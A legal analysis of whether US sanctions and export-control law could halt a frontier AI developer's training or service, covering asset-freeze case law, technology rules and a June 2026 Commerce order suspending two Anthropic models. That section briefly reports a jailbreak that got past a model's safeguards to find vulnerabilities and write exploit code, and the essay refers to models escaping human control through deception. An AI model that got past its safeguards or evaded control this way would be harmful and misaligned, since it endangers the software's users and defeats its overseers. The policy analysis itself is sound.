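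IEEPA also lets the Treasury freeze an organisation's assets before deciding whether to list it. Under this power, which Congress added in October 2001, the Treasury need only say that it is investigating. In February 2006 it froze about $1 million belonging to KindHearts, an Ohio charity it suspected of supporting Hamas. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio in *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, left the charity's first letter unanswered for more than a year and later "misplaced" a submission with 1,369 pages of evidence. For over two years it did not let KindHearts pay lawyers from its own funds. The freeze effectively closed the charity, although OFAC never made a final decision to list it.

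In the KindHearts case, the court ruled that a freeze is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, because it deprives owners of the use of their property. Other courts had disagreed because the government does not take title to frozen property. The Charity & Security Network reports that the court found violations of both the Fourth Amendment and the Fifth, which guarantees due process. In a later settlement, the Treasury agreed to take KindHearts off its list and pay the group's lawyers, and neither side admitted wrongdoing.

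In 2011 the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in a case about an Oregon charity that shared leaders with a large Saudi foundation. The Treasury was mainly suspicious of more than $150,000 from an Egyptian donor, which the charity had passed to the Saudi foundation and said was for humanitarian relief in Chechnya. OFAC froze the charity's assets in February 2004 without a warrant or an explanation. Judge Susan Graber's amended opinion in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012) upheld the listing because substantial evidence supported it, but found that freezing the assets without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. OFAC had also given the charity too little notice of the case against it, according to Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep't of Treasury*. The government did not seek Supreme Court review.

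These constitutional limits would slow the government more than stop it. Graber confined the warrant requirement to American organisations inside the United States and left open whether it applies when the President lists a company himself by executive order. Export Law Blog read the original 2011 ruling as allowing the Treasury to freeze assets first in an emergency and obtain a warrant before making the freeze permanent. In *Global Relief*, Easterbrook held that the government need not give a hearing before a freeze, because a warning would let an enemy move the money abroad. That reasoning fits an AI developer's weights, which someone can quickly copy out of the country, much better than it fits two data centres in Texas. Easterbrook also noted that an organisation can claim compensation if its freeze is found invalid, and a large developer's claim could be enormous.

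Holy Land lost its due process claim because the Treasury had reopened its case, given it 31 days to respond and then listed it again. A careful administration could follow the same steps with a developer. The greater obstacle is that the example developer has foreign investors, suppliers and customers, but no known connection with an enemy. All four charities, by contrast, were accused of supporting terrorists, and the court in Holy Land's case could reply that there was no constitutional right "to support terrorists" (quoted in OODA Loop, 2003).

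### Software that nobody owns

In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024) the Fifth Circuit held that IEEPA gave the Treasury no power to block the programs that their creators had made permanent. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody could change or delete the permanent programs or stop anyone from using them, so they were not property, however broadly the Treasury defined the term. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

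A developer's private weights are property under *Van Loon*, because the company can change them, delete them and decide who uses them. IEEPA would still require that a foreigner have an interest in them. Weights published for anyone to download are closer to the Tornado Cash software in that case. The company may still hold legal rights in them, but it cannot recall the copies or keep people from running them. The government could act against particular foreigners who used the model, and perhaps against servers in which they had an interest, but a sanctions order against the model itself would face the objection that succeeded in *Van Loon*, that software no one can control is not property.

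If the company sued in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, the judge would have to follow *Van Loon*, while the four charity rulings would be only persuasive. The case concerned "property", not "any interest", so it does not overrule the broad definition. But the judges gave IEEPA's words their ordinary meaning even though this left the government unable to block a tool that North Korea had used. A developer could ask the court to take the same approach to its shareholders and leased chips.

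### What IEEPA could stop, and how the developer could escape

The President could most easily use IEEPA to stop the developer from serving foreign customers. He could not normally use it to cut off Americans, unless he could freeze the whole company or show that a domestic shutdown was the only way to keep foreign attackers out. Even then, he would need to act on property in which a foreign country or national had an interest, such as leased chips that ran the service.

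An order to secure the weights would have the strongest justification, because foreign theft closely fits section 1701. The President could probably forbid the company to keep copies on foreign-owned machines or, again leaving aside the informational materials exemption, to transfer the weights to a foreign buyer. He could also demand sworn records about property in which a foreigner "has or has had any interest". But he would struggle to control copies that American staff kept on the company's own machines, because the weights belong to an American company.

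IEEPA mostly does not reach internal use or the training run. The President might exclude foreign employees and take away the leased chips, but American engineers could keep testing and training models on chips the company owns. The statute is therefore least useful against loss of control, where stopping training and internal use would matter most.

The developer could weaken even these powers by cutting its foreign links. It could buy out the fund, replace the leased chips with its own, take foreign nationals off the project and give up its overseas customers. It would lose revenue and skilled staff, but a company that expected its next model to be very valuable might accept those losses. IEEPA would then give the President almost no power over the developer, which would be an American-owned company with American staff, training on its own chips in Texas.

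To avoid needing a licence, the company would have to buy the fund's shares or the leased chips before an order froze them, because buying them is itself a dealing in property with a foreign interest. Even after a freeze, it could stop using the leased chips and continue the run on its own chips without a licence.

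## IEEPA rules that already govern American firms' technology dealings

The government has already used IEEPA to put lasting duties on American technology companies. The four sets of rules that matter for AI cover foreign suppliers of equipment and software, foreign customers of cloud companies, American investment in Chinese technology, and foreign access to Americans' data. Breaking any of them can bring IEEPA's penalties, including prison for wilful violations. An administration that wanted to stop training runs might hope to extend these rules in small steps, first requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, then to report large training runs, then to obtain licences for them, and finally prohibiting some runs altogether.

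### Foreign suppliers

In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American communications technology. His Executive Order 13873 lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit Americans from buying, importing, installing or using communications technology if a foreigner has an interest in the property, including an interest in the supply contract. A foreign adversary such as China or Russia must also own, control or direct the supplier, and the Secretary must find an unacceptable risk to the country. Commerce's regulations cover AI. The 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat, which courts blocked, relied on the same emergency.

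In June 2024, Commerce issued its first ban on a company's products under these rules, against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The ban bound Kaspersky's Massachusetts subsidiary, which had to stop new sales within a month and updates for existing customers by 29 September. Those customers could keep using the software without penalty. The ban is the closest IEEPA precedent for ordering a company incorporated in the United States to stop serving American customers, but Commerce could issue it only because the subsidiary belonged to a Russian group.

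The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 covers a whole industry, banning Chinese and Russian software for automated driving and for a car's outside communications starting with model year 2027, and the related communications hardware starting with model year 2030. Carmakers must file declarations of compliance and may apply for authorisation to do something the rule otherwise forbids. A carmaker under Chinese control may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if it builds them there.

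The example developer's Taiwanese chips would not trigger these rules, because Taiwan is not on Commerce's list of adversaries. If the company had used Chinese switches to connect its chips, Commerce could order it to remove the switches. The training run would probably stop while engineers replaced them, and could then resume.

### Foreign customers of cloud companies

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. The order required Commerce to propose regulations making American cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities, according to the preamble of the later rule, reproduced by Justia (2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report foreigners' large training runs. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden presented his order as an additional step under the 2015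 emergency over foreign cyberattacks, so he did not have to declare a new emergency.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed a single rule covering both duties. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would require each provider to have a written programme for identifying its customers. Before opening an account for a foreigner, the provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and check them against documents or other evidence.

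The provider would have to report to Commerce within 15 days if a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The report would give the estimated number of calculations in the training run, its start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the weights. It would also list any theft of weights or similar security failure in the previous four years. Commerce left the technical threshold for a "large" model to later interpretive rules.

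The proposal would also have let Commerce restrict cloud accounts in limited cases. If it found that a foreign person or country was using American cloud services for cyberattacks, it could forbid providers to open or keep the accounts concerned, or attach conditions to them. But providers would not have to act until 180 days after the finding, and many training runs would be over by then.

These requirements are not in force; AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports, but his own order on customer identification remains in effect. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued the 2015 emergency. It lists both orders among the steps taken under that emergency and notes that Executive Order 14110 was revoked.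 A President could therefore restore the instruction on training reports with a new order under the existing emergency.

Biden's order also required American companies building powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests, but it based that requirement on the Defense Production Act rather than IEEPA, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. The cloud requirements drew much less criticism than the domestic ones. The institute attributes this partly to the President's greater authority over dealings with foreigners and partly to bipartisan agreement about keeping advanced AI from China.

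### Investment in China and access to Americans' data

In August 2023 Biden declared another emergency, over the progress of rival countries in sensitive technologies. The Treasury rule under his Executive Order 14105 took effect on 2 January 2025 and restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. For AI, the restrictions depend partly on how much computation the Chinese company uses to train a system. An American investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal if training uses more than 10²³ operations, and the investment is illegal if it uses more than 10²⁵. The threshold for a ban falls to 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences, and the ban applies at any amount of computation if the system is meant for military use or mass surveillance. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell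 a prohibited stake.

Congress gave this programme its own statute in December 2025. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence law, added investment screening to the Defense Production Act and extended the screening beyond China to countries including Russia and Iran. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations. Congress made the restrictions independent of an emergency that a President could end, but they still target foreign companies. An American who invests in the example developer has nothing to report under either version, regardless of the size of the developer's next training run.

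The Justice Department's bulk-data rule is the only one of the four that might affect how a developer offers a finished model. It implements Biden's Executive Order 14117 of February 2024, which extended the 2019 emergency to foreign access to Americans' personal data. Most of the rule took effect on 8 April 2025. American companies may not sell large sets of such data to China, Russia or four other countries, or to people and companies tied to them. The thresholds are low, at 100 people for genome data and 10,000 for health or financial records. A company must meet federal security requirements before it hires staff or contractors in those countries who would have access to the data. The department can license exceptions.

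In one of the rule's examples, the American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on health records, which the chatbot can reveal when users ask. It would be illegal for the subsidiary to sell its parent access to the chatbot, because the subsidiary should know that the parent could extract the records. The rule would not stop the subsidiary from training the chatbot or selling it to Americans, who for the rule's purposes generally include foreign nationals living in the United States.

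### How far the rules go

IEEPA rules on technology often prohibit activities outright. The difficulty for a halt order is which activities they prohibit and which party must be foreign for them to apply.

| Rules | Furthest step | Who must be foreign | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain (Executive Order 13873) | Ban on a product or its sale | A supplier tied to a foreign adversary | In force |
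| Cloud customers (13984 and 14110) | Training reports, and a ban on some accounts after cyberattacks | The customer | Proposed only |
| Investment abroad (14105) | Ban on the investment | The company receiving the money | In force, with new regulations due |
| Bulk data (14117) | Ban on giving access | The person or company receiving the data | In force |

No IEEPA rule in the table requires a licence for a training run. When Commerce decided in November 2026 to require licences for some remote use of AI chips, it used another statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies in China that could not lawfully buy the best chips had apparently been able to rent time on them in other countries. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule to stop this.

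According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies from 19 November 2026. It covers data centres that provide computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The supplier or operator needs a licence if the total exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement also applies when someone uses the chips to train a model that then goes to one of these companies.

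Even this step may exceed the bureau's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has not passed, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. If it is doubtful that Commerce can license a Chinese company's use of rented chips, it would be even harder to justify requiring a licence for an American company training models in Texas.

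### One cluster, two customers

Suppose a company based in Shanghai wants to train a large model on a Texas cluster rented from an American cloud provider. Under the proposed cloud rule, the provider would have to identify the customer and its main owners before opening the account. It would also have to report the planned run to Commerce within 15 days and answer any further questions within another 15. If Commerce had evidence that the customer used American cloud services for cyberattacks, it could ban the account, subject to the 180-day delay.

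The new export rule would probably not cover the Texas rental. WilmerHale describes the rule as covering chips sent to a foreign country, and BIS (2026) said it was meant to prevent evasion through data centres in third countries. The provider would need a licence if it served the same customer from a large cluster in Malaysia. Subject to IEEPA's exemptions, a President who had declared a relevant emergency could prohibit the Texas rental because it is a contract with a foreign company.

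A year later the provider rents the same chips to the example developer for a run of the same size. The developer is a Delaware company, so it is a "U.S. person" under the proposed rule. If all its beneficial owners are also U.S. persons, the customer-identification programme requires no further checks and the provider has nothing to report. Commerce could not ban the account either, because it can ban only accounts for foreigners.

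The foreign fund would not itself be a beneficial owner of the developer, because the proposed rule counts only individuals who hold at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. A small stake would not normally give the fund's managers such control. If they did have it, the provider would have to identify them. The provider would have to report the training run only if the run was "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", and a shareholding alone does not obviously meet that test.

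The developer could come under the reporting duty by training a customised model for its German customer. In one of the proposed rule's examples, an American company trains a large model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, and that company is responsible for the report. But the example developer trains its own models mostly on chips it owns. No outside provider supplies those chips and could report on it, and the proposed duty requires a transaction, defined as a transfer of value. Renting the remaining chips from a foreign-owned firm makes no difference, because the cloud rule depends on whether the customer is foreign.

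### What a later law could reuse

The case for building on these rules is mainly practical. Officials enforcing a halt would need to know which companies were training large models, on which machines, and whom to contact. The proposed cloud rule would give them much of this information about foreign customers. Providers would have to certify their programmes every year and describe the tools they use to detect large training runs. Those tools would presumably monitor clusters that Americans also rent. Providers would also have to make reasonable checks on customers who claim to be American, so their compliance staff would at least establish who the domestic developers were.

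The rule defines a training run, a model weight and a "dual-use foundation model", a term that includes models that could evade human control through deception. A domestic law could copy these definitions almost unchanged, so lawyers and engineers would not have to settle what the terms mean during a crisis.

Less of this system is operating than the rules suggest. The cloud rule would provide the most useful information, but companies do not yet file any reports under it. The Commerce office that would receive reports of violations also runs the supply-chain rules, and Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* called it a nascent office that until recently had done relatively little enforcement. Its staff have gained experience banning products through the Kaspersky and vehicle rules, but checking whether a company has stopped a training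 run would require different skills.

The legal objection is harder to overcome. Commerce could extend the cloud rule to more foreigners, for instance by lowering the ownership threshold from 25 per cent to 5, and might defend this under the broad reading of "any interest" in the charity cases. The rule would then reach more American companies, but only because they had foreign shareholders, so two developers doing equally dangerous work could face different duties. If Commerce dropped the requirement of a foreign party and made every developer report, it would need a different statute, because it would be regulating Americans' dealings with one another.

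Courts would probably also defer less to the government. Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, argues that judges should defer most to restrictions that keep strategic advantages from adversaries, because these fall within the President's role in foreign affairs and often rest on secret intelligence. He thinks they should defer less to measures that resemble ordinary economic regulation. A ban on renting chips to a Chinese company fits his first category well, but an order to an American company to stop training a model because the model might escape human control does not, unless the government can show how stopping the run would keep an advantage from a foreign power.

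In June 2025 Trump issued an order limiting the sanctions under the 2015 cyber emergency to foreign persons. The White House said this would prevent their misuse against domestic political opponents. Trump could reverse the change with another order.

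## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued the closest thing so far to a halt order, under export-control law rather than IEEPA. The order covered only foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but all customers lost the models for more than two weeks.

### From launch to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted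 to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to it, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic had switched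 both models off for everyone, but its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department the following Monday to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

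On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. By his account, the government used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

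Lutnick wrote in his letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, a reason that fits export law better. A jailbreak could make that more worrying, but it does not show who would use it. A report that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos would have provided evidence of such a user. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this report had a single source and that Anthropic denied officials had ever raised the matter.

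Anthropic disputed both the evidence and the response. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

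If those tests are right, attackers could still get everything in the Amazon report elsewhere after Fable 5 went offline. But the tests are the company's own, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers found. Officials may have feared that a similar technique would expose more of the capabilities of the underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The government has not published its technical evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how realistic that fear was.

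### A permanent export law and a private letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. The Act has no expiry date and does not depend on a national emergency. The earlier Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in August 2001. Presidents then kept the export rules in force under IEEPA for seventeen years by renewing a national emergency annually, until Congress passed ECRA.

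Lutnick therefore did not need a proclamation, a finding under section 1701 or a foreign interest in Anthropic's property. Buying out its foreign shareholder and replacing its leased chips would largely free the example developer from an IEEPA order, but not from a letter like this one.

He used an is-informed letter, in which Commerce tells one company that a specific activity now needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce does not publish the letters, though broader public rules often follow them.

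Commerce does not appear to have officially published this order either. Bloomberg printed a leaked copy on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In late November, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* still listed only Anthropic's statement as its source and marked it "Non-official". Outsiders know about the legal basis only from the leaked copy and from people who have read it.

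Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before.

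The letter also relied on the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a controlled design to a French colleague is treated as having exported it to France. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

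### Why Americans lost access as well

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could see that an account had a Boston address, but a French student and an American student could share that address and even the account. The order took effect immediately, so any answer Anthropic gave before sorting its users by nationality might have been an unlicensed export.

Business customers made the problem harder. Many connect their own software to a model through its application programming interface (API). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee may use the model indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool that passes requests to it. Anthropic would have had to rely on each customer to know which of its staff were foreign and which of its tools used the model.

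No provision of the letter required the shutdown for Americans, which resulted from missing paperwork and software. A developer that had checked its customers' passports in advance, and made its business clients check theirs, could have continued to serve Americans. Such a system would be expensive and unpopular, but after the June order developers have a reason to build one. If one did, an identical letter might stop much less of its domestic service.

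### Training and the foreign staff

Lutnick's letter did not order Anthropic to stop training models or prohibit its American employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside the company. The letter uses the term "transfer (in-country)", which in the export regulations means a change of user or use within a foreign country, so it does not cover dealings between Americans in the United States. The same order would close the example developer's public service but leave both Texas data centres running.

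A broader letter could name a model still in training and bar foreign employees from working on it. This would have a stronger legal basis than the ban on customers. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and a foreign engineer who can open or copy them has probably received a release of it. Customers who use the model over the internet never receive the weights.

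Whether losing those engineers would stop the run depends on what they do and who can replace them. During a run, staff watch for faults, correct unstable training and restart the computation when something breaks. If American colleagues know the system well enough, they could probably keep the run going. If the only people who understand a critical part are foreign, the run might continue until that part failed and then stop. The company could also apply for licences for the foreign engineers, which would give Commerce a say in who worked on the model.

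A ban on foreign staff would probably harm the next model more than a training run already under way, because designing a model and testing new methods rely more on researchers' judgement. It could also make a dangerous model harder to repair. Rozenshtein warned that controls on weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. When Lutnick first relaxed the order, he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

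The June episode provides little evidence about how a training run would fare. Anthropic trained an improved safety classifier while the restrictions were in place, but a classifier is a far smaller project than a frontier model.

### Is using a model an export?

The main legal objection is that Anthropic's customers received only answers, while the model stayed on Anthropic's servers. BIS had taken the same view of remote software as of rented computing power, and Mayer Brown found the bureau's 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions still on its website after the Anthropic letter. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests its members also thought BIS needed new authority.

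The government's best reply is that access to a model starts to resemble a release of its technology if a rival can reproduce that technology from the model's answers. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access to a chatbot a deemed export when it does not do so for object code.

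Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that the model's answers might themselves be technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could cover an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyberattack tool. This theory is stronger because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its help with essays and spreadsheets. To defend that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

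The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but Commerce used it to require a licence for every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. A Canadian accountant needed a licence on the same terms as a Chinese intelligence officer. A letter limited to China and Russia would have fit the rule much better. The emerging-technology power isn't limited to particular countries, but the Act sets a procedure for using it. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, contains twelve questions that four members of Congress, two from each party, asked on 18 June. One was whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public notice process before it acted.

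Rozenshtein called the framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the letter leaked. The letter somewhat weakens that judgement because it names the models themselves as the controlled items, rather than only their weights or dangerous answers. According to Harvard Law Review, IEEPA would be an even shakier basis for the directive, partly because it has an exception for informational materials and partly because the Treasury's sanctions office has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

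### One company, in private

Critics also objected to how Commerce made the decision. Hoefer argues that a series of individual enforcement actions can become a general rule before anyone has debated it publicly. Other developers had no official way to read the letter, and they could not learn what would cause them to receive one.

They also had reason to wonder why only Anthropic received it. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center noted that a federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly did not plan to restrict rival models with similar abilities. The administration's allies denied any link to the Pentagon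 dispute. A week after the letter, Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). That seems inconsistent with Sacks's account of a company that refused to cooperate, though Trump may have meant its conduct after the order.

None of this proves retaliation, since the government was responding to a specific report about a specific model. Even the critical Center for American Progress concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

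The case for the order, made by the export lawyer Loveless in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that officials who fear a leak of dangerous capabilities should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, by the company's count, but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. DW reported that Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

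The outcome supports this defence only in part. Anthropic wrote that Commerce's AI testing centre had judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the original safeguards were already that good, it is harder to explain why the government had to withdraw the product from everyone while the company improved them. When Lutnick ended the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" but did not publish it.

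No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The order had lasted 18 days. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it is not publicly known to have received a letter. The administration cleared a broad release in July.

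## Whether model weights and outputs are exempt information or protected speech

A halt order that meets IEEPA's foreign requirements may still be blocked by an exemption that Congress wrote for books, films and posters. A model's weights are a file and its answers are mostly text, so a developer could argue that both are exempt information. If that argument fails, the developer can invoke the First Amendment, which, unlike the exemption, also limits every other law the President might use, including the export-control statute behind the June order.

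### What section 1702(b) exempts

Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, the President's power "does not include the authority to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" four kinds of activity. Two of them, humanitarian donations and ordinary travel, have little to do with AI. Paragraph (b)(1) protects "any postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that "does not involve a transfer of anything of value". Paragraph (b)(3), the informational materials exception, protects "the importation from any country, or the exportation to any country" of "any information or informational materials". It applies "whether commercial or otherwise, regardless of format or medium of transmission", and its examples include photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

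IEEPA originally protected personal communications but not informational materials. When sanctions hampered the exchange of such materials, the government routinely defended them by calling the harm incidental to a trade measure, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Marland v. Trump* (2020) explains. The government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and restricted how Americans could pay for material from Cuba. Congress responded in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which exempted informational materials. In 1994 Congress widened the exemption to cover any format and newer media such as compact disks. The conference report explained that no embargo may restrict, even indirectly, trade in information that the First Amendment protects.

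Despite the exception, the President may still restrict exports that would break the espionage laws and those controlled under two sections of the old Export Administration Act. Congress repealed both sections in 2018, when it passed the Export Control Reform Act. *OFAC IEEPA ECRA*, a note on sanctions law, warns that the repeal may indirectly affect the exception's scope. A developer could argue that nothing can now be controlled under a repealed section. The government would reply that the new Act replaced the old one, and a court would probably be reluctant to find that Congress had freed sensitive exports by accident. In early 2026 the Treasury's Iran rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials*, still excluded export-controlled items from the exception.

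The Treasury's Iran regulations add a limit that is not in the statute by denying the exemption to transactions in materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal. An American may buy a finished Iranian film but may not pay an advance for an unfinished one or help produce it. The regulations make an exception for prepaid subscriptions to widely circulated magazines.

The Third Circuit accepted this limit in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (Scirica, 2011). Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, marketed software called ChemPlan to Iranian customers. ChemPlan could project demand under variables the user selected. According to *Court Upholds Iranian Trade Sanctions* (2011), the judges held that the exception did not cover this "dynamic" tool. They said the Treasury may regulate materials made to one buyer's specifications but not mass-produced materials. A chatbot resembles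 ChemPlan in that it works out an answer to the user's question.

### TikTok in two courts

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department then barred American firms from distributing the app in their stores, hosting it or carrying its traffic. Officials said they were regulating only deals between businesses, and that users could still share whatever they liked. Two federal judges found that the bans probably violated IEEPA, but they interpreted the word "indirectly" in the statute differently.

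In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered what the government was trying to control. He reasoned that an official indirectly regulates something only if regulating it is among his goals, and that IEEPA allows burdens that are incidental to some other goal. According to its own documents, the government wanted to stop Americans' data from reaching China and to keep Chinese propaganda out of the United States. Commerce had defined the data as "text, images, video, and audio". Nichols concluded that both goals concerned informational materials, regardless of which companies the ban named.

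He illustrated the rule with the *New York Times*. The government might be able to close the paper for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, but it could not use IEEPA to close it in order to stop Russian propaganda, even if it acted only against the paper's banks, ink suppliers or internet hosts.

Nichols also found that the ban probably violated the protection for personal communications. The government had argued that users' messages involve a transfer of something of value because TikTok profits from them. He answered that telephone companies also profit from calls, which Congress plainly meant to protect, so the test is whether value passes between the people communicating.

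In *Marland*, three people who earned money from their TikTok videos sued in Pennsylvania. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2021), Judge Wendy Beetlestone considered the bans' effect on users rather than the government's description of them. The app would stop working for more than 100 million Americans, who could no longer exchange videos with some 600 million users abroad. She held that this effect was enough, regardless of what the government intended to target. Officials objected that her reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone", and she replied that Congress had already created one.

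Both rulings were preliminary injunctions, court orders that suspend a government action while the lawsuit continues. Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021, before an appeals court had ruled on the exception. A judge in Texas could follow either approach or neither.

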